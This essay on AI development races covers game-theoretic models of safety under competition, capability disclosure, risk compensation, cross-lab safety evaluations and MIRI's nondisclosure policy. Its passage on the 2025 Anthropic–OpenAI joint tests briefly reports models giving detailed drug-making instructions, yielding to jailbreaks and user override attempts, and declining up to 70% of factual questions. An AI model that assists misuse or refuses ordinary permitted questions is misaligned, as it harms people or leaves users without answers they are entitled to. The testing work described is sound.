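Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad a team thinks it is for a rival to succeed. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

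The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point, so when µ is 10, few teams can win that way. When µ is 0.5, even the weakest possible team can beat a fully cautious rival by dropping its own precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information, every team knows everyone's. The researchers thought AI in 2013 was close to the first situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. For each situation, the researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

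The case with no information is the easiest to work out. All teams face the same problem, so they choose the same level of safety *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, three things matter:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because capabilities are spread evenly over a range of width µ.
- Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because it can expect *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if a rival does. The gain from the cut is therefore ε*se*/µ.
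- It might have won without the cut, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The cost of the cut is therefore ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, teams choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. Otherwise the risk is 1 − µ/(*en*).

With private information, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. More capable teams are more cautious because they are likelier to win even with precautions, and would suffer the consequences of neglecting safety if they won. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster becomes likely only when even the most capable team is weak.

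With public information, the danger depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, again up to 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, for instance, it chooses 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected value of about 0.2. But it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would overtake it.

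Armstrong and colleagues derived the overall risk in each situation by averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have.

| Information | Risk of disaster for lower µ | Risk of disaster for higher µ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Private | 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], if µ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / [(*n* + 1)µ^*n*] |
| Public | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1) / [*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*] |

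A few examples show how much the information matters.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, a team with private information sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%. With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead, capped at 1. The lead also averages 2/3, but the cap lowers the leader's average safety to 0.58, so the risk is 42%.

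### When public information is safer

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about one another's capabilities and their own. But in their table, making private information public reduces the risk from 78% to 67% when there are two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5.

In that example, the strongest possible team has a capability of 0.5. With private information it chooses a safety level of only 0.33, because it can't tell how close its rival is. With public information it can see when its rival has a capability of 0, and then it takes every precaution.

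This happens across a range of values. According to the formulas, public information is safer than private whenever µ is no greater than *e* and *e* is below 1, however many teams compete. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it stays safer until µ reaches about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged the exception in the body of their paper and suggested encouraging teams to share information when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. Bostrom did not mention it when he cited the model.

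Secrecy reduces the risk of disaster by the largest proportion when capability matters far more than risk-taking. With µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, two teams face a risk of about 1% with private information and 10% with public information. The risk is lower with private information because a disaster then requires both teams to be weak, which is very unlikely when µ is large, while with public information they need only be close in capability, which is more likely.

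A laboratory deciding what to announce already knows a good deal about its own systems, so it is choosing between private and public information. In several of the examples, most of the extra risk comes earlier, when teams learn their own capabilities. This would be a reason for a laboratory not to test its systems if it knew exactly how much risk it was taking, as the teams in the model do, but a real laboratory may discover a danger only by testing.

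The model also leaves out everyone except the competitors, such as governments that might prepare for the technology and outside researchers who might respond to a warning. The 9 points of extra risk in the first example therefore estimate only the harm side of Bostrom's verdict, under invented conditions, with no estimate of the benefits to compare it with.

### Sharing code changes the race in another way

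Disclosing capabilities changes what the teams in this model know. Sharing code, which Bostrom expected to make races closer, can let more teams compete, which increases *n*, and narrow the differences between them, which reduces µ.

Disclosing capabilities and publishing code can therefore raise the risk by very different amounts. Two teams with private information, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2 face a 33% risk. If they disclose their capabilities, the risk rises to 42%. If they instead publish code that brings the number of teams to five and cuts µ to 1, it rises to 83%. But if the code attracts no new teams and reduces µ only to 1.9, the risk rises to 37%, less than if they had disclosed their capabilities.

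Even the effect of adding teams can vary. With private information, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues also listed sharing discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, which would lower the risk.

Announcing capabilities can also attract new competitors, as the quick imitations of OpenAI's o1 suggest. The Armstrong model treats information and the number of teams as separate, but a real disclosure may change both.

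### When the better team can lose

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it leads by only 0.001. This makes a close race very dangerous, because a tiny reduction in safety can decide the result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) made the outcome depend partly on luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models two states competing for a military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a new biological weapon.

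As before, each state's performance is its capability minus its safety. A state that is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where exp is the exponential function and *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

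Suppose two states know they are equally capable, and both choose safety *s*. If one cut its own safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning would rise by *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so it would gain *m*ε*se*/4. It would also lose ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*me*), and if this value exceeds 1, both states choose complete safety.

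| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety chosen by equal states (*e* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

When luck matters enough, rivals who know they are equally capable can still take every precaution, because cutting corners would add a lot of risk and only slightly improve their chances of winning.

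Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete less when public information shows they are far apart, but may cut safety to gain an edge when it shows they are close. As decisiveness falls, close rivals quickly become more cautious. States with private information change their behaviour more slowly, and weak ones continue to take risks because they suspect they are behind.

In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information was safer than private when *m* was below about 6, and private information was safer above that. At an *m* of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives only a 65% chance of winning, so the value is not extreme. The advantage of secrecy disappears again as *m* grows without limit, because the Armstrong formulas give a risk of 49% for both private and public information at these values of enmity and µ.

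An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presented this as a limit on the Armstrong result. An information hazard is a harm that comes from people learning something true. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is a hazard only when the race is decisive enough. Having no information is still always at least as safe as having private information.

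Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing an unfinished system. These races were more dangerous whatever the states knew about capabilities, because each state benefits less from its own caution. With no information, an enmity of 1 and equal responsibility for safety, states that were already cutting corners choose half as much safety as they do when only the winner can cause a disaster. Competing AI laboratories all test and release systems, so this version probably fits their situation better.

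In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argued that the Armstrong model does not fit how leading AI laboratories behave. The laboratories regularly published capabilities results and still invested significantly in safety. This is weak evidence for the newer model, since the laboratories might have invested even more in safety if they had known less about one another. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warned against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

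### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their argument with four cases from the history of military and space technology.

| Case | Information | Gap with a capable leader | What happened | Risk, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, 1950s | Private | Large, as the US believed | The US feared it was behind and built missiles rapidly | High |
| Space race | Public | Small | The US launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union's Sputnik | High |
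| South African nuclear weapons | Private | Small | South Africa built six weapons in secret without starting a race | Low |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Most states able to build weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, did not race | Low |

The missile race is the best example of secrecy intensifying a race. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. In 1961 the US learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, while the US had 40. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that credible disclosure of actual Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race.

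These cases make the mechanism easier to picture but do not test it well. The researchers chose them as illustrations, and the number of missiles a country builds does not show how carefully it builds them. South Africa may have avoided a race because no hostile neighbour was close to building a bomb, not because it kept its progress secret. Treaties and the threat of retaliation also influenced states' behaviour.

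The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US to forecast when it would finish a bomb. The government then greatly increased its spending on the project and devoted a smaller share to safety.

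If AI follows this pattern, disclosing capabilities will be safer early on, while progress is uncertain, and more dangerous near the end. A laboratory would then have to recognise when the final stage had begun, as it would under Bostrom's idea of sharing science and code early and withholding them later.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In late 2026, developers made two disclosures that come close to a real test, because they revealed capabilities but not methods. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of successive OpenAI models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

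OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own source code. Pachocki gave figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the loss is calculated per token with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

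Pachocki admitted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for developers to slow down together. Nobody had settled how to measure their speed. Pachocki proposed this loss as a common measure for setting binding limits.

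The figures let a rival see how quickly OpenAI was improving as well as how good its models were. Outsiders soon calculated the rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

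gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. To support it, gw combined the loss figures with public remarks by OpenAI's leaders and outside estimates of how long large training runs take. Even if the explanation is wrong, it shows how outsiders can use a disclosure about capabilities to guess at a company's training schedule.

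Rivals could also get a hint from the figures about which research was worth doing. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still producing gains. A rival that had doubted this would have a new reason to spend money on it. This spillover is mild because OpenAI revealed that an approach was working but not how to make it work.

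But the loss is an incomplete measure of capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, pointed out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A rival that looked only at the loss could badly misjudge how far ahead OpenAI was.

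### Would the figures make a race worse?

In the Armstrong model, whether disclosure calms or intensifies a race depends partly on what rivals already knew. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, so they already had reason to think they were close. The new information was mainly about the rate of progress and a model OpenAI had not released.

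Emery-Xu and colleagues think the answer also depends on how decisive the companies believe the race is. They suggested that competitors who expect fast and certain progress probably see the race as more decisive. Pachocki linked particular losses to particular abilities and thought an avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. Readers who believed this might conclude that even a small lead would matter a great deal. Pachocki's post could then have made capabilities more public and the race seem more decisive, the combination Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about. Nobody has measured decisiveness or enmity among AI companies, so this remains only a possibility.

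But in both models competitors choose their safety levels separately, whereas OpenAI published its figures to help competitors agree on limits. Armstrong and colleagues noted that agreements could move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium. Companies can hardly enforce a limit on progress if they keep that progress secret. Disclosing capabilities might therefore intensify a race unless the competitors have an agreement, in which case it might calm the race.

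Basing such an agreement on the loss rather than on computing power would account for gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing alone would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, of METR, as saying that much of the recent acceleration came from using computing more efficiently. But outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's measurement without its private code, and losses measured on different texts are not directly comparable. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that developers under a pretraining limit might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or use the time to find better training methods.

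Anthropic has since shared loss measurements, as OpenAI did, which is a modest sign of cooperation. But publishing a number is much easier than slowing down, and neither disclosure shows that the company has spent more time on safety.

### The warning about cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates.

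On 2 December, the National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that unreleased models had found the weaknesses behind this warning. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

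This is the kind of foresight Bostrom hoped for, and people could act on it without knowing how the models worked. Both companies brought their own move to the new standards forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organisations could do the same before criminals or hostile states found the weaknesses. The government also gained influence over a disclosure by private laboratories, without taking them over, through private reports made before the public knew what had happened.

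The publicity had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets, and that the companies and US officials then coordinated statements to calm people. Attackers also learned that there was something to find. The companies had already answered this concern by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

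The effect on other AI developers is harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the dates, which concealed which of them was ahead and by how much. In the Armstrong model, that gap determines how cautious a leader can be without losing its lead. Developers elsewhere learned that two American companies had reached an important capability, but not how far behind they were. Like the US during the missile race, they might overestimate the gap and hurry to close it. Publishing the dates would have helped them judge the gap, but it might also have helped attackers estimate how soon they could find the weaknesses themselves.

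## Does sharing safety techniques make rivals safer?

Bostrom wrote that sharing safety techniques, meaning control methods and analyses of risk, "seems unambiguously good", as long as the developer reveals little else by doing so. He was unsure whether disclosing capabilities would help.

If a developer can publish a safety technique without revealing anything else, its rivals learn nothing that would help them build a stronger system. But they become safer only if they adopt the technique and do not respond by taking more risk in other ways. Bostrom did not discuss either condition when he stated his conclusion.

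### What outsiders can add

Bostrom also wanted developers to involve outside researchers in safety work where they could do so without disclosing too much sensitive information. He thought that developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about abilities, and that outsiders may be more willing to do work that benefits everyone. A team that overrates its system's skill at chess finds out when the system loses, but a team that overrates its system's safety may find out only after a rare failure. Bostrom compared the situation to the debate between the flu researchers closest to the work and epidemiologists in a neighbouring field over whether it is wise to make flu viruses more transmissible in order to study them.

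Outsiders shift the balance towards safety only if they are more likely than insiders to work on it. Suppose that 10 of a laboratory's 100 researchers work on safety, and it lets in 50 outsiders, 15 of whom work on safety. The share of effort going to safety rises from 10% to 17%. If the laboratory already had 40 safety researchers, the same outsiders would lower the share from 40% to 37%.

A laboratory that is unusually devoted to safety might do better without outsiders, though Bostrom warned that most laboratories will think they fit this description. He also noted that outsiders might prefer capability work because it is more fun or a better way to show their skill. Both objections apply mainly to opening a whole system. Outsiders who receive only a control method or a list of known failures can do little capability work with it.

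### The cost of a free technique

Publishing a safety technique saves rivals the work of inventing it, but using it might still slow their system down, delay its launch or make it refuse useful requests. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from launching or detonating a nuclear warhead without a secret code. The locks make unauthorised use less likely, but forces that lose contact with their leaders in a war may be unable to fire. A country that knows how to build the locks might therefore decide not to use them.

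Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call the cost of safety a safety tax. In their model, competitors divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them keep up with their peers. A published technique can lower the tax by making a given level of safety cheaper. A rival can then spend as much on safety as before and become safer, or it can spend the savings on performance.

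The adoption of a safety measure depends on more than how much it reduces usefulness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats this reduction as an important predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one. Rivals' behaviour may also affect adoption.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice paid more and moved the player one and a half steps, but increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

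When an opponent chose unsafe, the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round roughly doubled. Players who fell behind also seemed to take more risks, but this was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The researchers had not registered either prediction in advance, and players risked only a payoff in a game. If AI developers behave similarly, a laboratory that sees a rival skip a published safety step will be more likely to skip it too. The publisher might then do more good by visibly using the technique itself.

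### When a safer system invites more risk

Even a rival that adopts the technique may not end up safer, because it may respond to the safer technology by taking more risk, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. Stafford and colleagues studied this effect, called risk compensation, in a model of two states racing to use a dangerous technology.

Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise by chance in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, where *e* is enmity, but both receive −1 if there is a disaster.

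In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, both states can hold back. They wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both deploy their most powerful version if they draw level.
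- Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version straight away.

A safety technique that cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 15% therefore ends the states' restraint. With the example's other values, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. Once that version's risk is below 17%, further improvements reduce the chance of disaster, because the states have no more dangerous version to switch to. But even at 5%, the lowest risk the example allows, the chance of disaster is about 5%, slightly higher than at the start.

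### How enmity changes the threshold

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why enmity matters. Two equal developers can each deploy a careful system or a powerful one. A powerful system always beats a careful one, and if both developers choose the same kind, each wins half the time. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and the risk is 2% if that system is careful. The payoffs are the same as in the Stafford model.

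If both developers are careful, each faces a 2% risk of disaster and a 49% chance of losing. Counting disaster as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm equal to the enmity, *e*, each developer's expected harm is 0.02 + 0.49*e*. A developer that switches alone to the powerful system is certain to win, so its expected harm is just that system's risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.4, the expected harm when both are careful is 0.216, so a developer will switch if the powerful system's risk is below 21.6%. Its rival then loses unless it switches too. This example assumes that both stay careful if neither can gain by switching alone.

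| Risk of the powerful system | Overall risk, *e* = 0.1 | Overall risk, *e* = 0.4 | Overall risk, *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| 15% | 2% | 15% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Suppose someone shares a technique that halves the powerful system's risk from 30% to 15%. With an enmity of 0.8, both developers were already using the powerful system, so the overall risk also halves. With an enmity of 0.4, both switch from their careful systems to the powerful one, and the overall risk rises from 2% to 15%. This leaves both worse off, with an expected loss of 0.32 instead of 0.216, but neither can do better by switching back on its own. With an enmity of 0.1, the technique has no effect, because the developers stay careful until the powerful system's risk falls below about 7%.

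Sharing a modest safety improvement is therefore more likely to help bitter enemies than rivals who are on fairly good terms. But more enmity never lowers the overall risk in the table, and Stafford and colleagues likewise found that it never makes the race safer, so this is not a reason to encourage it. A desperate rival is already running the greatest risk, so it has the most to gain from a technique that requires no sacrifice. It is also the least likely to accept one that slows it down.

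They extended the model to more than two competitors and to disasters that harm only the state responsible, and still found that safety improvements could backfire. But they marked the paper as preliminary, and their example depends on which version of the technology becomes safer. The technique in the example leaves the weaker version's risk at 5%. If the technique made the weaker version safer instead, states would have less reason to give up that version.

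### How much restraint there is to lose

In other models, risk compensation usually cancels some or all of the benefit without making matters worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model that Trager, Stafford and Dafoe built with two colleagues. After a safety breakthrough that everyone shares, companies may build riskier systems to outcompete one another until the total risk returns to its original level. The total could rise further, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considered highly unlikely in practice. If companies have already reached the highest performance they practically can, they cannot trade the extra safety for performance, so the breakthrough reduces risk.

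Risk compensation can occur without a race. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a single laboratory that chooses a level of capability *C* after others have done an amount of safety work *S*. Humanity survives with probability e^(−*C*/*S*), and if it does, the laboratory values the result at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much it prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no AI if *S* is below *k*.

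With *k* = 1 and safety work *S* = 1, the laboratory deploys nothing and survival is certain. When *S* doubles to 2, the laboratory chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival falls to 61%. At *S* = 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance falls to 47%. If the laboratory cannot or does not want to go beyond a capability of 3, further safety work raises the chance of survival to 69% at *S* = 8 and 90% at *S* = 30.

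Aviation followed a similar path. Few people would have flown if aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more flights and more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from reckless flying.

The racing experiment also offers some evidence about how people respond to lower risk. Fernández Domingos and Han capped the risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. Their statistics and fitted model indicate that players made somewhat more unsafe choices under the 10% cap than under the higher ones, although a figure caption gives the opposite result. They found no difference between the 60% and 90% caps.

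If the statistics are right, the players compensated only partly. Each player's risk was the limit multiplied by the share of unsafe choices. Someone who chose unsafe half the time under the 60% limit faced a 30% risk. Under the 10% limit, even a player who always chose unsafe faced only a 10% risk. But the researchers added the 10% version after seeing their first results, so the comparison is weaker than one planned from the start.

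How much risk compensation matters for AI depends on whether developers are holding back. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that developers are already going as fast as they can, so a safety technique would not make them less cautious and sharing it is simply good. The essay's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but expected more once developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits at great risk. By 2026 leading laboratories sometimes kept their most capable models unreleased, partly for safety, so a shared technique could lead them to release models they would otherwise have withheld.

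The commenter also pointed out that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are. This matters because the developer who most underestimates a danger may be the one to go ahead. Bostrom grouped analyses of risk with control methods, but they can have opposite effects. A new control method gives developers a reason to deploy something they had thought too dangerous, whereas evidence that a system deceives its users gives them a reason to wait, even if nobody knows how to fix the deception.

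Stafford and colleagues suggested, based on their model, that researchers might sometimes wait to share a technique until it greatly reduces the risk, or work on making a less powerful version of a system safer so that states choose it instead. Waiting has a drawback if rivals are already deploying their most dangerous systems, since the technique would have made those systems safer at once.

A developer could also share its knowledge conditionally. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the pact because it gains from doing so. This addresses risk compensation more directly than publication does, because the laggard accepts a limit on what it may build. But the leader needs to know what the laggard is doing, and the pact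 does not cover developers that have not joined.

### What developers have taken from one another

AI developers have widely adopted at least one method published by their rivals, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and Anthropic, Google and Meta later used it for their own chatbots. It made the models more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers, so companies had a commercial reason to use it. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that the method may also have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

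Developers still differ in their safety methods. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Both companies have published their methods. Researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and Thinking Machines Lab wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. These differences do not mean that some of the models are unsafe, and variety makes a shared flaw less likely.

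Tests are easier to adopt than training methods because a developer can run them without changing its product. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create situations for another model and examine how it behaves. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic hoped the exercise would help the field develop better ways of testing.

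Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of their joint alignment tests in August 2025. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

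It is harder to tell what either company changed as a result. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which flattered users less, made fewer false statements and resisted misuse better. But OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, before the results came out, and said Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. It did value some of Anthropic's more unusual tests, including one about whistleblowing, and called for more standard testing tools.

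If OpenAI already knew about most of these weaknesses, the exercise gives little support to Bostrom's argument that insiders deceive themselves about safety. But a company has reason to play down what a competitor taught it, so its account is weak evidence either way. The evaluators were also competitors rather than the disinterested outsiders Bostrom had in mind. A competitor has a motive to look hard for faults, but it also knows that its own models are being tested in return.

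OpenAI's tests for false statements showed why a company might not want to copy a rival's safer behaviour. Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided many errors but made the models less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements when they could not use tools such as web browsing. Either company could have moved its models towards the other's behaviour, but OpenAI's models would then have been less useful and Anthropic's would have made more false statements.

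## Can safety research be shared without advancing capabilities?

Bostrom's favourable verdict on sharing safety techniques holds only if there is little spillover into other kinds of information. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the control problem, decided that it could not count on this. Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

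### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its work

MIRI wanted to clear up confusion about basic ideas, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI at a chosen task, rather than improve existing AI systems. Soares thought a successful theory might or might not help people build more capable AI, and he used two examples from mathematics to illustrate these possibilities.

Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors by storing a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. For example, if a square has an area between 3.9 and 4.1 square metres, its sides are between about 1.97 and 2.03 metres long. Working out how to calculate this way takes careful thought, but it doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's results turned out like this, Soares wanted to distribute them as widely as possible.

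Soares was much less sure that publishing MIRI's results would do good if they turned out to be like probability theory. The people who developed machine learning relied heavily on probability theory, even though it cannot by itself recognise cats in photographs and a programmer can build a system that does without thinking much about it. He also thought it very difficult to predict which other ideas an insight might lead to, perhaps five or ten years later, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

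Soares and Bostrom drew opposite conclusions from the possibility that advanced AI was far off. Bostrom thought a long wait made early publication safer, because the ideas would probably have spread anyway by the time advanced AI arrived. Soares thought it gave other researchers more time to turn an insight about safety into a stronger system, whereas MIRI's theory could hardly speed up advanced AI if deep learning was already close to producing it. They were considering different harms, since an old publication has little effect on one developer's lead over another but can still start a line of research that makes advanced AI arrive sooner.

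Some of MIRI's reasons had little to do with danger. Writing for outsiders took time, few machine learning researchers found the institute's theories useful, and readers often misunderstood them. Soares also reported that he and other researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and assess its risks before releasing it more widely.

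Soares expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback from outsiders and show donors what their money had funded. Other researchers would be unable to build on its results. The longer MIRI waited to publish a result, the less time others would have to use it, and the more likely someone was to waste effort rediscovering it.

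Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, thought the move was useful, if only because the field would learn what happens when an organisation does this. Readers also debated the policy under Bensinger's forum post *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). One reader thought it was very bad for building a research field but sensible for an institute that cared only about its own progress. Another pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its publications. A student planning a dissertation on related problems dreaded duplicating unpublished results, but still thought the policy might be beneficial.

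The field learned less than Clark had hoped. In December 2020, MIRI reported disappointing progress in the research it had begun in 2017 and said it was looking for other plans. By 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Because most of the work stayed private, outsiders can't tell whether publishing it would have helped safety, sped up AI development or made no difference. They also can't tell how much the lack of outside feedback contributed to the disappointing progress.

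### Human feedback, from safety research to product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides more evidence about spillover, because researchers published it and companies built products with it. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge. More ambitious proposals needed some of its parts, especially a way to learn from a limited number of expensive human judgements.

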